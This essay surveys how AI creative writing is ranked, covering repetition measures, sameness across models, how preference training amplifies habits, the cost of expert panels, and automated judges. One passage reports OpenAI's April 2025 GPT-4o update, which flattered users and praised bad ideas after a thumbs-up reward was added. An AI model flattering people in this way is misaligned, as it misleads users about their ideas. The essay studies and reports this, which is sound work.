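| Stock phrases | Using set constructions more often than people do | 15% | 27 to 44 |

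The opener score is the most relevant here because it depends on several texts by the same model. If a model writes *N* texts for a task and a share *p* of them start with its most common five words, the score is

100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

The subtraction is needed because even a model that never repeats itself has a *p* of 1/*N*. Mistral Large scored 91.2, which means about 92% of its attempts at a task, on average, began with the same five words. The figure was about 54% for the median model and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most varied.

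Some of this repetition is harmless. In one email task, 78% of all attempts had the same opening, and most emails to Carol should start by greeting her. But when the researchers removed greetings and headings, Mistral Large's score fell only to 90.0, and the order of the models barely changed.

Total scores ranged from 21.1 for Kimi K2.6 to 40.6 for Mistral Large. Claude Fable 5 had the second-highest total, at 35.6, and began about 69% of its attempts at a task in the same way. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, led Arena's Creative Writing ranking in November. The versions and tasks differ, so this isn't direct evidence that Arena rewards repetition, but the same test would be worth running on stories by Arena's leaders.

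Roongta and colleagues are cautious about their total score. They tried 500 other sets of weights, and none gave the same order of models. When they resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large's rank stayed fixed. The opener scores show which models repeat themselves most, but not how much more they repeat themselves than people do, because no human writers attempted each task ten times. None of the tasks asked for a story or poem.

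The researchers also ran an arena in which visitors picked the sloppier of two texts. Its results had almost no correlation with the slop scores (−0.07), but there were so few votes that chance could explain most of the differences between the 18 models' ratings. Even with more votes, the two measures might not have agreed fully, because each visitor saw only one text from each model and couldn't tell how often a model reused its opening, the feature on which the models differed most.

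In all 72 comparisons, the models used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts of the same kind, which contradicts a common complaint about AI prose. Some of the human texts were short, which may explain part of the difference. A model can evidently use unusual words and still begin nearly every email the same way.

### When different models have the same idea

Jiang and colleagues looked for repetition of ideas as well as words, and compared models with one another. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means practically the same meaning.

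For 79% of combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

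Random pairs of answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair baseline because those pairs mostly answered different requests. Two people who write metaphors about time will also produce similar texts, and the study doesn't show how similar. The clusters are more convincing than the averages, because 25 poets making 50 attempts each would surely find metaphors other than rivers and weavers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

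Similarity between models limits what an arena can reward. If both poems compare time to a river, the voter can only choose the one that uses the metaphor better. A voter who would have loved something stranger can only signal this by choosing "both are bad", and may not think of the alternative without seeing an example. The ranking could compare the available texts perfectly even if every model's writing left out most of what a poet might try.

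### Popular with many, treasured by few

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern argues that benchmarks favor the lowest common denominator. They judge each text in isolation, so they don't penalize a model for repeating itself from one text to the next. They also reward average popularity, so a model gains little by writing something that only some readers would love.

A side-by-side vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a conventional ghost story slightly better than a strange one, but would forget both within days. The other 40 would reread the strange one for years. The conventional story wins 60 to 40, though the strange one might win easily if readers could say how much each story meant to them.

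Gwern accepts that there is a place for comforting, predictable art, and objects only when models can produce nothing else. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern adds that the loss of variety is easy to overlook, because each text looks polished and the sameness shows only across a large collection. SlopBench and *Artificial Hivemind* support this point. The evidence is weaker for Gwern's claim that ordinary readers prefer tuned models' poems because the poems are so alike. General readers leaned towards AI prose in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but they may have preferred it because it was easier to read.

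Gwern proposes tests that score a set of texts instead of a single one. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary and so on. Its score is the number of rounds before it starts to repeat itself. In another, models write stories with no moral, and other models try to state the moral. The more their answers agree, the lower the storyteller scores. Such tests also need a check on quality, since a model could score well by writing nonsense.

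### How preferences become habits

The sameness matters more because developers use people's preferences to train new models as well as to rank finished ones. They usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and to imitate good replies. They then ask people to choose between pairs of replies, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. Chi and colleagues, for example, trained one on votes about websites. The reward model gives each reply a score, which works like a competitor's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then adjust the first model to write replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

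This last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a chatbot sets 20% of its ghost stories in fog, and readers choose the foggy story 55% of the time when the stories are otherwise equal. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then

new odds of fog = old odds × e^(0.20/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the share of foggy stories rises only from 20% to 23%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.05 to 93%. Readers' taste is the same in each case, and 45% of their choices still go to the story without fog. The chatbot gives nearly everyone fog because it gets the higher reward for each story separately, and nothing in the reward depends on its other stories.

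Votes can change a model's habits quickly, although developers do not choose β to produce fog and a real reward model responds to thousands of features at once. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the votes on the chatbots the agents had trained, and three days to improve those chatbots. In the first round, the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes. The median answer of the chatbot that gained the most in the second round grew from 61 tokens to 508. Many of those longer answers were probably better, since 61 tokens is only about 45 words, but votes also make a shift in length easy to learn.

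The most direct evidence of lost variety comes from experiments that train the same model with and without human preferences, as *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) does. On a summarising task, the model trained on preferences did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but its summaries of any one text were much less varied than those of a model trained only to imitate examples. Summaries leave less room for invention than stories, so the loss may be larger or smaller in fiction.

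Preference training is probably not the only cause. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on two other possible causes, training on text from other AI models and a lack of variety in the original training data, and they leave open which cause matters most. Near-identical answers became rarer when they used a method that allows less predictable word choices, but 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

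### When approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI found that users' approval of individual replies could be a poor guide to how much they would like a chatbot over time. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. It later acknowledged that it had paid too much attention to short-term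 feedback.

These ratings came from ChatGPT's own users rather than Arena, and the fault was flattery rather than dull fiction. The case is still relevant because readers enjoy the first compliment, as they do the first plot twist, but the twentieth makes them doubt all the others. A rating of one reply measures only that initial enjoyment.

### Can the same methods restore variety?

None of this shows that AI writing is getting worse. Voters have consistently preferred newer models, and Gwern, one of the harshest critics of chatbot prose, wrote in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) that models had become good enough for a person to select good work from their output. Gwern's method is to have a model generate many ideas, rank them and develop the best. This requires a patient editor, whereas Arena's visitors see the first attempt. Even the best of fifty attempts can't be very original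 if they all share a subject, such as rivers.

Developers can also train for variety directly. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight in training to good stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. Their best model, which was small by commercial standards, wrote stories about as varied as those in a human collection and close in quality to GPT-4o's. So preference training can preserve variety, and the loss of variety in other models partly reflects what their developers chose to reward.

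An arena could collect preferences of this kind by showing visitors five stories from each model and asking which set they would rather keep. A model that ended all five with a dead narrator would then lose votes for the repetition. But ten 300-word stories would take more than twelve minutes to read, and few visitors would spend that long on one vote, so the arena might have to pay its readers or use very short forms such as haiku.

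### Watching what readers do

Another option is to measure users' behaviour instead of asking for a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that visitors to compar:IA were less likely to ask a follow-up question when the first pair of answers was slow to arrive. Each doubling of the wait cut the chance by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 22%. The votes couldn't reveal this effect, because a delay that affects both answers doesn't make either of them lose. Measuring behaviour might also reveal sameness that both answers share.

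A user's actions are harder to interpret when the output is a story. Someone who asks a follow-up question may want another chapter or may be trying to repair a bad first one, and someone who leaves may be bored or satisfied. Agent Arena's record of whether people download a file has a similar weakness, since people also download files they never open.

Reading behaviour is also ambiguous. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, people reread an answer in 54% of trials, most often the one they then chose. Those who reread tended to agree with other readers about which answer was better, while slower reading and repeated switching between the answers were associated with disagreement. Longer reading time could therefore indicate absorption or confusion, and a model trained to maximise it might learn to write sentences that are hard to follow.

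Actual use of a model is harder to fake than a vote for it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, suggested ranking models by how much people use them through OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Its customers use models for their own work, so they have a reason to leave one that does it badly. But their choices also depend on price and speed, and a model popular with programmers would rank high even if users didn't like its stories.

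For fiction, an arena could follow up after the vote. A week after a battle, it could ask willing voters which of the two stories they remember, and offer them a new story by either model without revealing the names. Only the more interested readers would reply, so the results wouldn't represent everyone who voted. But someone who voted for a story with a scream and a chase might remember the quieter one a week later and ask for another by the same model.

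## Can expert judgement of writing be collected at the scale of an arena?

Paid judges can be required to read both stories to the end, which solves one problem with the arena vote. But each of their votes costs money, while Arena's visitors cast 1.5 million votes on creative writing in exchange for free use of chatbots. The number of paid votes needed for an expert ranking depends mostly on how close the models are in quality.

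### The price of telling two models apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models trained writers prefer. By the usual standard, the test should have only a 5% chance of naming a winner between two equal models, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the better model wins a share *p* of decisive votes, the test needs about

votes = (1.4 / (*p* − 0.5))²

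A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means *p* is 0.529, so the test needs about 2,400 votes. With fifteen minutes per vote, a judge could read two 1,000-word stories, which takes about eight minutes, then look back over them and write down a reason. At an assumed $50 an hour, each vote would cost $12.50.

| Gap between the models | Win rate | Votes | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50.6% | 59,000 | 14,800 | $740,000 |
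| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 | 600 | $30,000 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 | 95 | $4,800 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 | 25 | $1,250 |

To have a good chance of detecting the four-point gap at the top of Arena's Creative Writing ranking in November, the researcher would need twice the 29,000 votes mentioned earlier. With 29,000, the researcher would have only an even chance.

The hourly rate may be too low. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) paid 50 creative professionals $350 each just to fill in a questionnaire for *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, a study of how designers judge AI work.

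However, an arena may need fewer votes from experts because they see larger differences between models. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, trained writers' choices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 200 points ahead of GPT-4o, while general readers showed little preference between the two. Detecting a 200-point gap takes fewer than 30 votes, which would cost about $375.

### What a whole ranking would cost

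A ranking of 20 models contains 190 pairs. Testing each pair separately at 20-point precision would take 456,000 votes and cost $5.7 million. The Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of votes needed, because a vote between models A and C also helps to compare A with B. If the votes are spread evenly over the pairs, 45,600 votes (19 × 2,400) are enough and would cost $570,000.

Collecting as many expert judgements as there are votes in Arena's Creative Writing category would cost about $19 million and require about 190 readers working full-time for a year. Arena raised $200 million in October, so the cost alone doesn't rule this out. Paying experts to rank only the crowd's top ten models would cost about $270,000, but it would exclude any model that trained writers would love and the crowd ranked lower.

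All these figures assume that votes are independent, which they aren't if the same judges vote repeatedly. Suppose 30 judges each cast 80 votes on the same two models. They differ in taste, so one judge might choose A 40% of the time and another 60%. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of votes by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of votes per judge and *r* is the correlation between one judge's votes. With an *r* of 0.05, the divisor is 4.95, so the 2,400 votes are worth only about 485 independent ones. However many votes the 30 judges cast, they can never be worth more than 30/0.05 = 600. Ten votes each from 240 judges would be worth about 1,660, so it is better to recruit more judges than to keep the same ones reading.

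Reusing a few prompts causes the same problem, because one model may happen to do well on those prompts. Some repetition is useful, though, because two judges have to read the same pair of stories to measure how often experts agree. Having a second judge read one pair in ten would add 240 votes and $3,000 to a 20-point test.

The results also go out of date quickly. Arena added 13 models to its text ranking in September 2026 alone. Even if the scores of all older models were known exactly, each new model would need about 2,400 votes for 20-point precision. Judging all 13 would cost $390,000, though a panel could save money by skipping the small models that nobody expects to lead.

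### Hemingway-bench

Surge AI, which distrusts both quick votes and automated scores, uses expert judges for Hemingway-bench, its ranking of AI writing. According to Surge AI, the judges include professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy editors. All had scored highly at both writing and evaluating writing over hundreds of tasks on the company's platform.

The prompts mix everyday requests, such as bedtime stories and emails to a landlord, with harder ones, such as a poem in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. Judges compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and score the overall quality of each. They also rate eight narrower qualities: understanding of what the user implicitly wants, creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour.

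One example published in Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* suggests why slow reading matters. The prompt asked for a story about a man who gradually realises that his whole life has been staged for a television show. The judge wrote that the story by the model Kimi K2.5 made no sense at first and became clear only in the third paragraph, but still preferred it to a more obvious rival. A hurried voter might have given up on it. However, Surge AI has published two versions of the judge's explanation. Both begin the same way, but in one the losing story is said to leave nothing to the imagination, and in the other it is called predictable and slightly too long. The company seems to edit its examples, so they are no substitute for the original judgements.

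Surge AI reported more than 5,000 comparisons when it launched the ranking. The total is now probably around 30,000, based on the width of the current confidence intervals and assuming the scores use the same scale as Arena's. At $12.50 each, 30,000 comparisons would cost about $375,000.

In late November 2026, Surge AI's rankings page, *DAYJOB*, listed 48 entries for Hemingway-bench. This table compares the ranks of nine of them with their ranks in Creative Writing on Arena on 22 November. Where Arena lists a Claude model at more than one setting, the table gives the higher rank.

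| Model | Hemingway-bench rank | Score (95% interval) | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1,110 (1,091 to 1,130) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 | 1,105 (1,084 to 1,126) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 1,095 (1,071 to 1,118) | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 1,093 (1,069 to 1,117) | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 1,056 (1,031 to 1,081) | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 1,052 (1,037 to 1,066) | 35 |
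| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1,045 (1,029 to 1,061) | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 1,042 (1,026 to 1,058) | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 1,016 (995 to 1,037) | 27 |

Three more Gemini models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fifth to ninth place. The first four models are within 17 points of each other, too close for Hemingway-bench to separate. With intervals this wide, it can reliably detect gaps of about 40 points.

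### Do the experts disagree with the crowd?

Hemingway-bench and Arena largely agree on which models are strong and which are weak. Across the 17 models whose names match on both, the rank correlation is about 0.89. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, ranks 47th of 48 on Hemingway-bench and 237th of 425 on Arena. Among the nine models in the table, the correlation is only about 0.5, though nine is too few for a precise figure.

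Some of the differences are too large to be chance. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.7 Flash by 11 points. On Hemingway-bench, Gemini leads by 60, and the two intervals don't overlap.

The judges' expertise may explain this, but the two rankings also differ in other ways. Hemingway-bench combines creative, business and everyday writing in a single score, so a model's rank depends on the mix. Surge AI wrote that GPT-5.2 was excellent at emails and marketing copy but struggled with creative tasks. The models' settings differ too, as Surge AI listed Claude Opus 4.6 at its default setting in August, while Arena's entry uses a high-effort one. Arena also adjusts its scores for length and formatting. Surge AI could remove one of these differences by publishing a separate ranking for creative writing, and its judges' ratings of eight qualities would help explain the rest.

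Surge AI also runs Antidote, which ranks models on their answers to everyday questions and uses doctors, lawyers and engineers as judges rather than writers. Its top seven models are all in the top eight on Hemingway-bench. The same models may be good at nearly everything, or Surge AI's way of choosing and instructing judges may give its panels similar tastes. In either case, a high rank on Hemingway-bench is not evidence of literary talent in particular.

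The ranking also lags behind new model releases. It includes none of the top five models in Arena's Creative Writing category, although all five appear in Surge AI's other rankings. Two of the ranking's newest entries, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, joined Arena on 2 September. The three models that led Hemingway-bench at its launch, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have fallen to 12th, 10th and 23rd. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first in Surge AI's *Leaderboards* in the spring, with 1,093 points, but had dropped to sixth by November, with 1,073, after stronger models were added.

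Outsiders can't check much of this. Surge AI advertises "Hours, Not Seconds" of evaluation, but its account of the method omits how long the judges read, how many there were and what they were paid. The account mentions one comparison in which several judges were unanimous, but not how often judges agreed overall. It also doesn't explain how the company calculates the platform scores it uses to select judges. If judges earn high scores by agreeing with their colleagues, the company could be screening out skilled readers with unusual tastes.

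Surge AI also sells training data and expert evaluation to AI developers, so it profits if they believe that expert judgement is better than a crowd's. That is a good reason to ask for the votes behind its ranking, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. Arena publishes at least some of its votes.

### Arena Expert selects prompts, not voters

Arena's own "expert" ranking, Arena Expert, uses votes on the site's most difficult prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, rather than votes from a panel of experts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes them as "the hardest prompts from expert users", but Arena in effect judges expertise by the prompt and doesn't require voters to prove it.

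Inferring a voter's expertise from their prompt is reasonable in some fields, because the person who writes the prompt also votes on the answers. Someone who asks about a rare drug interaction in precise medical terms probably knows enough to notice a bad answer. The inference works less well for fiction. A sestina is a difficult form, with six end-words that recur in a fixed order, but anyone can ask for one narrated by a magician without being able to judge the result.

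The category "Writing, Literature, & Language" has the same limitation, because Arena also defines it by its prompts. It could include both a novelist's request for help with a chapter and a student's request for an essay on a novel. The category therefore shows which models people prefer for this kind of work, whether or not they do it professionally.

Based on an analysis of 139 models, LMArena recommends Arena Expert for telling the leading models apart. Larger gaps between models would reduce the number of votes needed, but they wouldn't show that the voters were better judges, since a ranking by length could also produce large gaps.

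Arena could learn more from its votes by asking voters about their writing experience. If 1% of the votes in Creative Writing came from trained writers, Arena would already have about 15,000 expert votes at no extra cost. Spread over 425 models, that is only about 70 battles per model, which is too few for a detailed ranking but enough to test whether trained writers and other visitors choose differently overall. SEAL Showdown already ranks models separately by users' profession. People can lie about their profession, so an arena would need to check at least a sample of their answers.

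### What professionals agree about

Even verified professionals sometimes disagree, and Hopkins and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, which a benchmark should preserve instead of treating as error. They recruited 28 freelance professionals in 13 countries to judge AI-generated advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The work followed three stages of a design project: finding an idea, developing it and making final corrections.

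For each prompt, the professionals compared the outputs of four anonymous models in pairs. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. The study collected 5,940 comparisons, but the dataset the researchers describe as public contains 3,174.

The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how good it looked. They also tended to agree about obvious faults, such as illegible text. When all the outputs were competent, their choices depended more on personal taste. One evaluator of brand images thought all four were usable and chose the ones with more "sense of life".

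Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement among judges to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last, as the professionals focused on details such as lettering. For web pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the last stage every model produced an acceptable page. Agreement therefore depends on the quality of the work as well as the judges' skill.

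The study is small, as the researchers acknowledge. They also wrongly claim that no model led all three stages in any field. In their results, Gemini 3 Image came first at every stage for brand images.

The findings apply only partly to prose, which is not one of the five fields. Fiction also has checkable faults, such as a missed word limit or a chair that appears in a scene set in a diner booth. If writers resemble designers, they should agree more about these faults than about voice or endings. But a designer can see an illegible headline at once, while a reader has to remember the booth to notice that the chair is wrong. Novelists also break rules on purpose more often than web designers do, so even an apparent mistake can be a matter of taste.

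*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a less clear pattern when it asked researchers to compare reviews of the scientific literature on AI topics. The table shows how often two experts gave the same verdict on each question.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which review would be more useful overall? | 86% |
| Which covers the relevant papers better? | 83% |
| Which organises earlier work better? | 64% |
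| Which supports its claims better with citations? | 56% |
| Which suggests better directions for research? | 56% |

The experts agreed no more about whether citations supported claims than about research directions, even though citations can be checked. Perhaps many judged by impression, since checking properly means opening the cited papers. If so, experts will agree about checkable matters only if they have time to check. Their high agreement on overall usefulness is less impressive because the reviews varied enormously in quality. The reviews' best and worst sources were more than 1,200 points apart, whereas the top 15 entries in Arena's Creative Writing ranking are within 43 points of one another.

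Hiring more experts makes a result more precise, but it doesn't make the experts agree. Suppose 60% of all trained writers prefer story A to story B. A sample of 100 writers would measure that share to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about one. About 40% of the larger sample would still prefer B, and its size would be no reason to think they had misread the stories.

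An expert ranking should therefore report how far its judges agreed. An average score may be enough for coherence or following instructions. For voice, readers might learn more from seeing whether a model divides trained writers or mildly pleases nearly all of them. Hopkins and colleagues similarly argue that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't.

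### Arenas for specialists

Scientific arenas find qualified voters in two ways. LitReview Arena selects them in advance. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and asked them about their research areas, publications and the papers they knew well. They screened the answers and gave each person only topics that matched their background. Before voting, the experts read instructions not to be swayed by fluent prose or a long list of citations, and they had to explain their choices in writing.

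The researchers collected about 3,000 judgements this way, or nearly 30 per expert. Each careful reading produced verdicts on all five questions. The arena also included reviews written by people, and AI systems won only 208 of 904 decisive comparisons against these reviews (23%). A writing arena could similarly include a few published stories to show how far the leading chatbot is from a good human writer.

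*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for data analysis whose users select themselves. They upload their own data and compare two complete reports on it. People with a real dataset to analyse have a reason to care about the answer, but the researchers don't describe any check on users' expertise. Presentation also seems to have influenced users' choices, since reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them.

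Letting voters select themselves didn't produce many votes either. DSArena collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months, while Arena's Creative Writing category gained about 6,000 in two days. At its own rate, DSArena would need more than four years to score its 12 models to within 20 points.

### Finding judges of fiction

LitReview Arena's screening would be hard to copy for fiction. A researcher's publications show fairly well which topics they understand, but a writing degree or a published novel doesn't show that someone reads other people's work carefully. A poet may also be a poor judge of thrillers, so an arena would have to match judges to genres.

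Expert judgement may not always require published authors. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, quasi-experts such as English teachers came close to professional writers' ratings of short stories. Quasi-experts are easier to find and probably cheaper, though judging poems may still require poets.

An arena could also test whether candidate judges notice a contradiction planted in a story, or whether they make the same choice when shown a pair they have judged before. These tests measure care and consistency without rewarding a particular taste, so they are fairer than removing judges who disagree with the majority.

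The hardest thing to verify may be that judges read the stories themselves. A judge paid by the vote can save time by pasting both stories into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The arena would then pay $12.50 for an opinion it could have bought from the chatbot for a few cents. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded participants who used AI to write their explanations, but a judge could still take a chatbot's verdict and explain it in their own words.

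Voting patterns might reveal some of the judges who use chatbots to vote. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two AI judges agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, but one of them matched the experts only 61% of the time. A judge who agrees with a popular chatbot much more often than with other judges may therefore be using it. This would be reason to ask the judge about it, but it wouldn't be proof, since some people share a chatbot's taste. Supervised reading sessions would be more reliable, but they would raise the price of each vote and exclude judges who live far away.

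## Can automated judges stand in for skilled readers?

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. It can compare two stories for a few cents, whereas an expert's vote costs about $12.50. At three cents each, the 45,600 comparisons in a ranking of 20 models would cost about $1,400 instead of $570,000. The saving is useful only if the automated judge picks the stories that skilled readers would pick.

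### Two kinds of judge

The simpler kind of automated judge is a general model, such as Claude or GPT, that is told to choose the better of two stories or to score one story against a rubric (a list of criteria). It isn't trained for the task, so its judgments depend on its general training and the wording of the instructions.

The other kind of judge is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices, so it learns the taste of whoever made them. Fein and colleagues trained one with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving a strength to each story instead of each chatbot. If the model scores story A at 1.2 and story B at 0.4, it predicts that readers will choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. Developers adjust the model so that its predictions fit thousands of real choices, and it can then score stories that nobody has read. Some reward models write a verdict instead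 of giving a number, and some write an explanation first.

### EQ-Bench

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a ranking by Samuel Paech, uses a general-purpose model as its judge. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each chatbot writes three texts for each of 32 prompts, which test things such as humour, romance and spatial awareness. The judge marks the texts against a rubric, and also compares them in pairs to give each chatbot an Elo rating.

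Paech has also tested the judges. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a 2024 trial in which each candidate judge marked writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. One measure of a judge's skill was how closely its marks followed Arena's scores. That measure makes sense for predicting what the public likes. But if a developer picks a judge because it agrees with Arena, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

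It is unclear which model judges the official writing ranking now. Surge AI describes the judge as Claude 3.7, which EQ-Bench also named in 2025 as the judge of its sister test of emotional intelligence, but instructions for running the writing test use a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. A change of judge could reorder the ranking even if the chatbots stayed the same.

### From marks to comparisons

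Lech Mazur's story benchmark originally ranked models only by the marks their stories received. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven language models graded each story on 16 questions about qualities such as plot, atmosphere and originality. A model's score was its average mark out of ten. The last ranking of this kind, from August 2025, covered 50 models.

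The benchmark's judges now compare two stories that use the same ten elements and report how much better one is. A Thurstone model, a statistical method closely related to Bradley–Terry, turns these margins into ratings. Because the elements match, neither chatbot gains from an easier set. Comparison also helps when most stories are competent, because a judge that would give nearly all of them an 8 still has to choose between two.

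Scoring texts individually and comparing them in pairs can produce different rankings. Suppose one model writes nine stories that score 9 and a tenth that scores 0, while another always writes stories that score 8.2. The second model has the higher average, 8.2 to 8.1, but loses 90% of comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports the same tendency in experiments. Individual scores gave more reliable rankings overall but could underrate strong models with rare, serious errors. Pairwise comparisons were better at identifying such models, though their rankings took longer to stabilize when ties were frequent.

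Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy of Mazur's results when they changed from marks to ratings, because its index of AI capabilities requires scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The ratings, like Arena's, depend on which other models are in the pool. LLM Stats mixes the two kinds of score in its EQ-Bench list, where Grok 4.1 Thinking leads with 1,721.9, also shown as 172,190%, and a Qwen model follows with 87.5%.

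However, companies retire old language models, and an 8 from a panel of seven models keeps its meaning only as long as the same seven do the marking.

Mazur's new judges also disagree sharply with experts about some models. In April 2026 they ranked Claude Opus 4.7 third, Claude Opus 4.6 fourth and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th of 23 models. On Hemingway-bench, Surge AI's expert ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 30 points ahead of both Claude models in November. The compulsory elements may explain part of the difference, since fitting ten of them into 500 words tests problem-solving as well as storytelling.

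### A judge of Reddit's taste

LitBench tests judges on pairs of human-written stories that Fein and colleagues took from a Reddit forum. Both stories in a pair had at least 10 upvotes, and the counts differed by at least 25%. The more popular story had appeared later, so its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. The researchers then removed pairs until the longer story was the more popular one about half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

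Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. A Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on Reddit users' choices. Selecting the training pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A judge trained on 1.03 million pairs without the correction for length levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured the longer story.

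The automated judge's target is what this forum likes. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humour. In a separate statistical analysis, introspection and dark humour counted in a story's favour, while long explanations of an invented world counted against it. A judge that favours these features might well reward a chatbot for using the same twist in every story.

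The researchers also tested their judge on new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain compared the two stories and chose the judge's favourite 56.4% of the time. This is rather weak support for the judge, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart, but Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

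Readers' own disagreements also limit how well any judge can do. If two readers agree about a pair with probability *a*, a judge can match an individual reader at most

(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

of the time. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed about 55% of the time, which gives a limit of 66%. For the trained writers, who agreed about 77% of the time, the limit is 87%. If Fein and colleagues' readers were like those general readers, their judge got about 40% of the way from a coin toss to the best possible result.

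The same judge did worse on most other groups' preferences. It matched 53.8% of 1,959 choices from Arena, so even two popular audiences can have quite different tastes. Fein and colleagues also tested it on four other collections, and it scored above 54% on only one, where it reached 66.8%.

One of those collections, where the result was 47.8%, pairs AI drafts with versions edited by experts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained their own judges on 1,282 such pairs, counting the edited version as better. These judges are trained to match expert taste as it appears in corrections. An editor's corrections show what is wrong with a chatbot's paragraph, but they may be little help in deciding which of two clean, complete stories is more original.

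### When errors no longer give the answer away

A judge can often pick the better text by spotting mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. They discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better.

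Fourteen general models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Four reward models that give only a score averaged 52.7%. The best judges were clearly better than chance, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7% in English and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro at 68.7%.

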